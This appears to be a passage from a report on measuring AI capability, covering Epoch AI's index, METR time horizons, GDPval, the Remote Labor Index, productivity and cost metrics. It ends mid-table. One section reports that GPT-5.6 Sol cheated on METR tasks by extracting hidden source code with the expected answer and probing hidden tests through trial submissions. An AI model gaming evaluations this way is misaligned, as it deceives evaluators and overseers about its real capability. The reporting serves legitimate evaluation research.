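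They would still measure only the odds of correctly answering questions like those in the set. If a model's odds of answering coding questions correctly rise 2.7-fold, a software firm still can't tell how much more of its work the model can do, because the questions may omit much of the job, such as finding out what a customer wants.

Joel Michell has pointed out another oddity, which Lewis retells. Item response theory gets its intervals from models' inconsistent success near the limits of their ability, so better questions could make the intervals disappear. If questions were perfect, each would have a level of ability above which models always passed and below which they always failed. A model that passed ten questions would rank above one that passed nine, but nobody could tell how far apart they were. Lewis is unsure how damaging this is, since a question that models pass with varying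 probability carries more information than one with a sharp cut-off. But that defence works only if the inconsistency reflects ability and not just noise in the test.

### Profiles on scales anchored outside the models

An alternative is to give each model several scores. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all scaled to match the general one. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. But these scores depend on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Whenever Epoch AI adds new results, it refits the whole index, which can slightly change the scores of even those models that have no new results.

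In 2025, Zhou and colleagues proposed ADeLe, a framework whose scales don't depend on the AI systems being tested. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes how it rates what each question demands on 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge as well as demands such as attention. A language model reads each question alongside written criteria and gives it a level on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. A long sum might rate high on quantitative reasoning and low on attention. The language model doesn't see how any AI system answered, so a new release can't change the scales.

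Evaluators can then measure how a model's success rate falls as each demand increases and report a profile of its abilities, without deciding how much weight to give mathematics relative to coding. They can also see when the tests have shifted, because a new benchmark full of reasoning questions would have high ratings on the reasoning scales. But the results depend on how well the criteria capture each ability and how consistently the language model doing the rating applies them.

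A level on one ADeLe scale needn't be as demanding as the same level on another. Romero and colleagues try to fix this by tying each level to the share of the world's population that could answer such questions:

level = −log_*B*(share of people who would succeed)

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. This makes "above human level" a more precise claim, because a model that can answer level 3 questions in some kind of reasoning can do what about one person in a thousand can.

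No test has sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues estimate these shares. They start from questions with known human results, including some from the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model each question, a description of the people who took it, and their success rate. The model then estimates how the world's population would do, allowing for factors such as age, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school.

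To check the method, they had the language model estimate the results of whole samples from those of smaller groups within them. They report low errors for their best prompts and say the order of difficulty stayed mostly the same. This shows that the method can extrapolate within the tested populations, but it is weaker evidence about people no survey reached. The highest levels concern abilities so rare that an ordinary sample would contain few or no people who have them.

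Romero and colleagues treat their levels as a ratio scale, which goes too far if the levels are meant to measure amounts of ability. Each step up the scale multiplies rarity by the same factor, but it needn't add the same amount of ability. On a similar scale for sprinting, with a base of 10, the fastest of 8 billion people would be at level 9.9 and the hundredth fastest at level 7.9, though their 100-metre times would differ by only a few per cent. The levels also describe how hard questions are for people, and a question that few people can answer may be easy for a model trained on text that contains the answer.

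After Romero and colleagues made the scales comparable, they found that current AI systems score higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

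## Measuring by the length of human work

METR measures AI models in a familiar unit, the time a skilled human takes to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but a model that has moved from one to the other hasn't necessarily doubled in capability.

### From timed humans to a time horizon

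Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data to another format |
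| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve a research engineering problem in machine learning |

METR timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, and METR counted every attempt as a pass or a fail. Where a task had a graded score, METR set the pass mark at human performance. It then fitted each model's results with the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses:

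chance of success = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of a benchmark from AI results, whereas METR uses the logarithm of human time. The formula is simpler when written in odds:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 is about four times 15, so *β* was about 1. The formula then gives the model a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

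### Horizons and doubling times

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) describes the change, gives these values among others:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
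| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

How fast horizons double depends on where the trend starts and which suite it uses:

| Trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Starting later leaves out the slower early years. Changing the task suite also steepened the recent trend, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figure for the whole period didn't change, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023.

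These trends are based on few tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to four, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original researchers explains that the team wanted a metric people could interpret, even though it uses data inefficiently. Good tasks are costly to make, so the team made only as many as it needed for acceptable error bars. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them.

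### The March 2026 correction and the 16-hour limit

METR found a mistake in its fitting program in early 2026. The program penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes.

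Estimates this close to the top of the suite are still fragile. As a test, METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. In the original data, Opus 4.6 had failed some of these easy tasks, which flattened its curve. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

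Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

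No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and METR treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. METR leaves models with such horizons out of the trend, as does *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents. In a February 2026 progress report, METR called the suite "nearly saturated". According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), Claude Mythos, which METR put at 16 hours or more, became the last model on the plot in May 2026. In August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed version 1.1 as current.

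### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used trial submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

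| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model completed tasks within the rules, but it may understate what the model could have done if it had tried honestly. Evaluators have the same difficulty with refusals. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids treating them as failures but removes all the data for several long tasks. Counting them as successes credits Sol with programming work when it had instead found flaws in the test.

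METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warned that many people overstate the precision of its measurements and draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence. A 12-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours.

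The horizon also doesn't describe 12-hour tasks in general. A program scores every task in the suite, and most of the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unfamiliar situations and limited resources. The average task had about three of them, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. But success rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness is a better reason to doubt how long the horizon is than how fast it is growing.

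In other fields, the time a task takes humans may be a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time and AI success were only weakly correlated.

### Is twice the horizon twice the capability?

Time is an attractive unit because it has a true zero and everyone knows what an hour is. It also allows a single scale to cover models from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, whereas no ordinary benchmark could usefully measure both.

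But treating the horizon as an amount of capability has odd results. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. (The figure for Opus 4.5 is lower than the 320 minutes in METR's January table, presumably because of the March correction.) The difference is 426 minutes, so a routine upgrade would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which amounts to 293 minutes.

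Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the same upgrade is only 40% as large as all the earlier growth combined. But such comparisons eventually become possible for any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

Counting in doublings gives a very different result. Going from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 293 minutes takes about 13 doublings, and going from 293 to 719 minutes takes another 1.3, so the upgrade was about a tenth as large as the progress between GPT-2 and the upgrade. Both counts use the same measurements, so choosing between them requires an argument about what capability is.

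### Human time and difficulty

Lewis offers an argument for counting in doublings. He proposes that human working time rises exponentially with difficulty:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Suppose a task at difficulty 1 takes someone 10 minutes. By this formula, tasks at difficulties 2 and 3 take the same person 100 and 1,000 minutes. If an AI model can handle tasks one level harder each year, its horizon grows tenfold a year. The horizon can therefore grow exponentially even if AI ability rises steadily, because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty.

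Some evidence supports this. Psychologists have found that the times people take on tests roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as one would expect if differences in ability and difficulty multiply the time. Lewis also finds that a model's time horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points it gains on METR's suite, so steady gains in score correspond to exponential gains in the horizon. But the data fit either description, and Lewis accepts that choosing between them is partly a matter of taste.

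His formula also implies that a task's length depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they timed people on problems in METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models performed as the contractors' times predicted. Suppose a model has an even chance of completing a repair that takes a contractor ten hours and a maintainer one. Its horizon is ten hours in contractor time but one hour in maintainer time. An employer whose staff know the code well should therefore expect much less from the model than its published horizon suggests.

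The choice of which people to time affects the level of the horizons more than their trend. If one group always takes ten times as long as another, switching from the faster group to the slower one multiplies every horizon by ten and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

### The same progress in different units

One reader replied to Lewis that Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons express the same progress in different units. The mathematics largely supports this. If *β* is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, which is the Bradley-Terry formula for a contest between a model of strength *h* and a task of strength *t*. Doubling the horizon doubles the model's odds on every task. The logarithm of the horizon therefore behaves like an Elo rating, and each doubling adds about 120 points. So a rating that rises in a straight line can describe the same results as a horizon that grows exponentially.

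The equivalence is exact only if all models have the same slope. METR's tests suggest this is a reasonable assumption, since a single shared slope predicted held-out results better than any other curve it tried.

Lewis already agrees that the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different axes, and reports that the logarithm of the horizon correlates well with the ECI. He sees this as a problem because people see steady progress in one graph and an explosion in the other. The reader's reply shows that the measures are compatible but gives no reason to treat either as proportional to capability.

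Even equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard for AI to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs almost linearly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures, and much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

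They also estimated each model's ability directly, as a number without a unit. After rescaling, these numbers almost matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than the improved horizons they had calculated. METR's figures therefore seem to work well as ability scores labelled in minutes. The labels are least reliable between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability corresponds to a large change in task length. If METR adds longer tasks, the relationship between time and difficulty could bend again.

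### The join between short and long tasks

The faster growth since 2024 might come partly from how METR combined its tasks. SWAA tasks take up to 30 seconds, and HCAST tasks start at a minute. Lewis suggests that HCAST separates models more sharply because each of its tasks is roughly a chain of small actions. A small gain in accuracy per action can raise the score much more on an HCAST task than on a SWAA one. Models that improved at a constant rate would then appear to speed up once they had mastered SWAA and moved on to HCAST.

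Lewis finds that progress does speed up at about that point, where models pass about a quarter of the suite. Kwa and colleagues had also noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary. His explanation would account for the strange result that Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR edited out its short failures. When a single curve is fitted to all the tasks, its slope falls between the gentle slope for short tasks and the steep one for long tasks, and the edit brought it closer to the steep one.

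But the join is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. An early analysis by Kwa and colleagues used only HCAST and RE-Bench, so it had no join. Horizons doubled about every six months across models released from 2023 to early 2025, and about every three months across the 2024 models alone. These estimates suggest that growth sped up even without the short tasks, but they are based on very few models, and the researchers warned against extrapolating from them.

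The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to developers' rising spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up so much of computing budgets that its share can no longer rise as quickly. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, METR would need many tasks of every length and models from before and after 2024.

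### Failure at a constant rate

If a model can do a day's work, why can't it do two days' work by repeating the process? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple answer. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

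chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with an even chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The table compares this formula with METR's curve for a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1:

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
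| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Ord's formula and METR's are close for short tasks but differ widely for long ones. Ord judged by eye that his formula fitted the original results about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. His formula would make sense if a long task consists of many steps, each of which must succeed, and models rarely recover from mistakes.

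Later results fit a strictly constant failure rate less well. Ord's formula makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but in the current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper it is between a sixth and a quarter. For Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but METR's fit gave little more than one hour. METR also tried a more flexible survival curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. This curve predicted held-out results about as well as the usual one.

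Ord anticipated that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, averaging over them would produce a success curve that falls more slowly for long tasks, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Averaging could also affect the results for people. In METR's data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half but was still above 20% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. A constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his formula). People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the average may mix strong and weak workers.

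The formula is most useful as a warning about reliability. For a one-hour half-life, it gives these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

A model with a 12-hour half-life could do tasks of only up to ten minutes at 99% reliability. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. Nobody has properly checked these predictions at high success rates, because METR's task suite is too small to measure rates of 95% or more with confidence.

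## Measuring by economic value

Money has two advantages as a measure of AI. It is a ratio scale, so $200 is still twice $100 after both are converted to another currency, and people already care about it. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis calls economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress. A doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, while it is an open question whether anyone should care if the ECI reaches 300.

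How informative an amount of money is depends on the transaction behind it. Researchers have priced the tasks in a test, measured how much more people produce with AI, and looked at what customers pay. These approaches measure different things, and none measures capability alone.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of paid office work. From the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, OpenAI picked 44 occupations that involve mostly computer work and earn the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

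For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts compare two unlabeled pieces of work, one by an AI and one by a professional in the experts' own occupation, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour, and graders agree only 71% of the time. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

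OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain doesn't show how close either model comes to a professional's performance.

A win rate also counts every loss equally, though some losses would cost an employer much more than others. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.

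### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses jobs that freelancers have already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After filtering these and adding projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including animated advertisements, 3D models and floor plans. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, while the mean time was 28.9 hours.

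Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The record has risen quickly:

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
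| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 21.3%.

Better test conditions probably explain part of the rise. The original agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and Brand and Burnham report a one-hour time limit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July agents had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. The centre had not yet studied how much the extra spending helped.

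Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, based on 218 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Even if the model had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, so their absence raised its score by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Using human judges matters much more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from people. It ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, so it could help compare models, but its percentages would have overstated the economic value two- to threefold.

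The RLI also reports dollars earned, the total price of the projects an agent completes. The share of dollars earned can differ greatly from the automation rate, because a few projects cost thousands of dollars. An agent that completed 24 projects at the median price of $200 would automate 10% of the projects but earn $4,800, or 3.3% of the $143,991 on offer.

### Why 74% and 4% can both be right

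In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, so a reader could take either figure as AI's share of computer work.

Brand and Burnham suggest that RLI projects are harder partly because they take people longer. But they also describe APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take about two hours. The best score on it was 30%, well below the best score on GDPval, whose tasks take longer. The Center for AI Safety later found that success on the RLI doesn't fall as projects take people longer, so it doesn't report time horizons for the test.

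The type of work is a better explanation. GDPval is mostly research and writing, usually delivered as text or office documents. The RLI leans towards images, video and 3D design because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result. Models were weaker at this work, and their tools made it harder. For example, the agents' Linux desktop couldn't run Photoshop, so they used a less capable substitute.

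Neither test is a representative sample of the economy. The RLI leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and GDPval gives the AI everything it needs in a single clear request. When OpenAI cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Employers may get less from a model than its score suggests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but nobody had tidied them up to suit a public benchmark.

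### Effects on people at work

Studying people at work avoids the need to build a realistic test. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%.

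The random assignment makes this good evidence about those programmers and the tools of early 2025. It is weaker evidence about beginners, unfamiliar code or later tools. METR reported on a larger follow-up in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took about 4% less, but the margins of error on both estimates included zero.

METR thought the follow-up probably understated the benefit of AI. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without it, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks on which they expected it to help most. This made a fair comparison harder to find as the tools became more useful. Lewis notes that METR's productivity estimates ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain over a period when time horizons rose from about one hour to five. Productivity clearly didn't increase fivefold along with the time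 horizon.

Gains can look much larger when measured by counts of output. In a 2026 study of 802 developers, pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) reached 2.09 times their baseline. The ratio is valid for pull requests, but a programmer can split one change into several, and reviewers may reject some. A comparison with an earlier baseline can also include the effects of other changes, such as new staff or deadlines, unless the study tracks a similar group that went through the same changes without AI.

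Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code reached customers. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The same tools could therefore appear to make programmers up to 2.8 times as productive, 1.3 times as productive or no more productive, depending on whether researchers count coding activity, releases or downloads.

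A bottleneck could explain the difference between activity and releases. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while design, review and testing take as long as before. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Downloads depend on how many people want the software, which more releases don't increase.

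According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR has also estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold. This figure describes the pace of research at one company, with its particular staff and computing power, and doesn't mean the model is 1.9 times as capable as an earlier one.

### What prices and revenue mix together

If a firm pays $1,000 a month more for a better model, it presumably expects at least that much extra benefit each month. Willingness to pay is useful evidence because the buyer knows the work and risks real money. But it measures the upgrade's value to that buyer, which may have little to do with how much more capable the model is.

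Revenue is a less direct measure of capability, since it is price multiplied by sales. A company that doubles its customers at the same price doubles its revenue, even if the model hasn't changed. Competition can reduce revenue by forcing down the price of the same model. Investors may also subsidise low prices to win customers, and a supplier may invest in an AI company that spends the money on the supplier's products.

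Revenue leaves out much of AI's economic value when prices are low. If someone would pay $100 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, the company records $20 in revenue and the customer gets the other $80 of value as consumer surplus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Because no company received this value as revenue, the estimate depends on assumptions about what people would have paid.

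Product design affects prices too. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Customers can pay double to get answers from the same model 2.5 times as fast, so the higher price reflects the value of time. Fable 5.2 also costs considerably less than Fable 5.1, the weaker model it replaced, so ranking the two by price would get their capabilities in the wrong order.

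Ability and economic value can differ widely, as they do for robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A sudden fall in prices would raise it sooner, even if robots became no more capable.

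### What a finished task costs

Cost is more informative when the result is fixed. If two systems produce equally acceptable reports, one for $2 and the other for $10, the first does that job for a fifth of the cost. But the comparison must include failures and the time people spend checking.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated this for GDPval. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

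expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of the review, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the cost of having the expert do the task alone. On average, *R* was $86 and *H* was $361. The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than the expert, before and after this correction:

| Model | Win rate | Model's cost alone | With review and repairs |
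|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

Using GPT-4o costs more than doing without AI, even though it looks by far the best value in the first comparison. To save any money, a model has to succeed on at least 24% of tasks, because the review costs 24% as much as the expert's work. Even a free model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the expert if someone still had to review everything.

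These figures favour the models by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. But they ignore that employers often review human work too, which favours the experts.

The RLI has a related measure called autoflation. It is the percentage fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can complete only the second, for $20. The total falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%. This percentage is meaningful, but the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, then at its 15.8% success rate each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with a median human price of $200. The real cost was lower because most projects finished within the budget.

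### Prices per token and per task

AI companies usually charge by the token, but customers want finished work. In 2025, the price per token could fall while the cost of attempting a task rose. GPT-5's list price was half GPT-4o's for input tokens and the same for output tokens. But the GDPval table implies that an average attempt cost about 7 cents with GPT-4o and 76 cents with GPT-5. The GPT-5 attempt cost almost eleven times as much because its extra reasoning tokens outweighed the lower input price.

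In November 2026, the cost per task of OpenAI's Astra model fell more than its price per token. OpenAI charged 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and had also trained the new model to use fewer tokens. The average cost per task in a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis fell by 36%, from $6.24 to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

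Models with the same token prices can differ widely in cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI says that Astra beat Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI's comparison used Fable's maximum reasoning setting but a lower one for Astra, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

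GPT-6.2 Sol allows a cleaner comparison because it matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A buyer whose work resembles the index's tasks could therefore expect similar results for much less money. The two models may still succeed on different tasks, so a buyer with specialised work should compare them on that work.

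### Intelligence per watt

Energy can replace money in these comparisons, which removes the effects of subsidies and profit margins. Researchers at Stanford University and Together AI proposed "intelligence per watt", which divides a model's accuracy by the power it uses. Clark reports in *Import AI 435* that this ratio rose 5.3-fold in two years for models small enough to run on a personal computer, as both the models and the chips improved. The test used only single questions, so it didn't cover long conversations or projects.

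The 5.3-fold gain is in accuracy on those questions, and dividing the scores doesn't show that intelligence grew by the same factor. Like any ratio of test scores, the 5.3 figure would change on a harder set of questions.

The problem is worse with a score that has no true zero. Suppose GPT-5 ran on 100 watts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 80. The two versions of Epoch AI's index then give opposite results:

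| Scale | GPT-5, score per watt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2.65 and 1.81) | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Current (150 and 130) | 1.50 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 is more efficient on the index's original scale, while Sonnet is more efficient on the current one. Dividing the index by watts doesn't give the index a true zero, even though watts have one.

It is safer to fix a set of questions and a required accuracy, then compare the energy each system uses to reach that accuracy. A 20-watt system that takes 10 seconds uses 200 joules, while a 5-watt system that takes a minute uses 300. If both reach the required accuracy, the first uses a third less energy, although it draws four times as much power.

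## Checking whether a capability metric is valid

Whether a metric is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The same scores can be good evidence about which of two models to try first without being evidence that one is twice as capable as the other. A metric that is valid for one use therefore has to be checked again for each new use.

People use the same scores for different purposes. Branford and Kraft list four uses: developers look for errors in their models, buyers choose between products, operators and regulators judge whether a system is ready for release, and researchers study what models can do in general. A developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change broke anything needs a score that stays the same when nothing has changed. A regulator worried about attacks on power grids needs a test that covers the relevant skills.

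A sensible way to begin is to write down the conclusion the decision requires, such as "model A will fix more of our bugs than model B". These nine checks then test whether the metric supports it:

| Check | Evidence that would meet it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defined construct and system | A written definition of the ability, and of the model, harness, settings and budget | Two readers disagree about what a right answer shows |
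| 2. Justified scale | A reason why equal gaps, or equal ratios, mean equal amounts | An equally good scoring rule reverses the claim |
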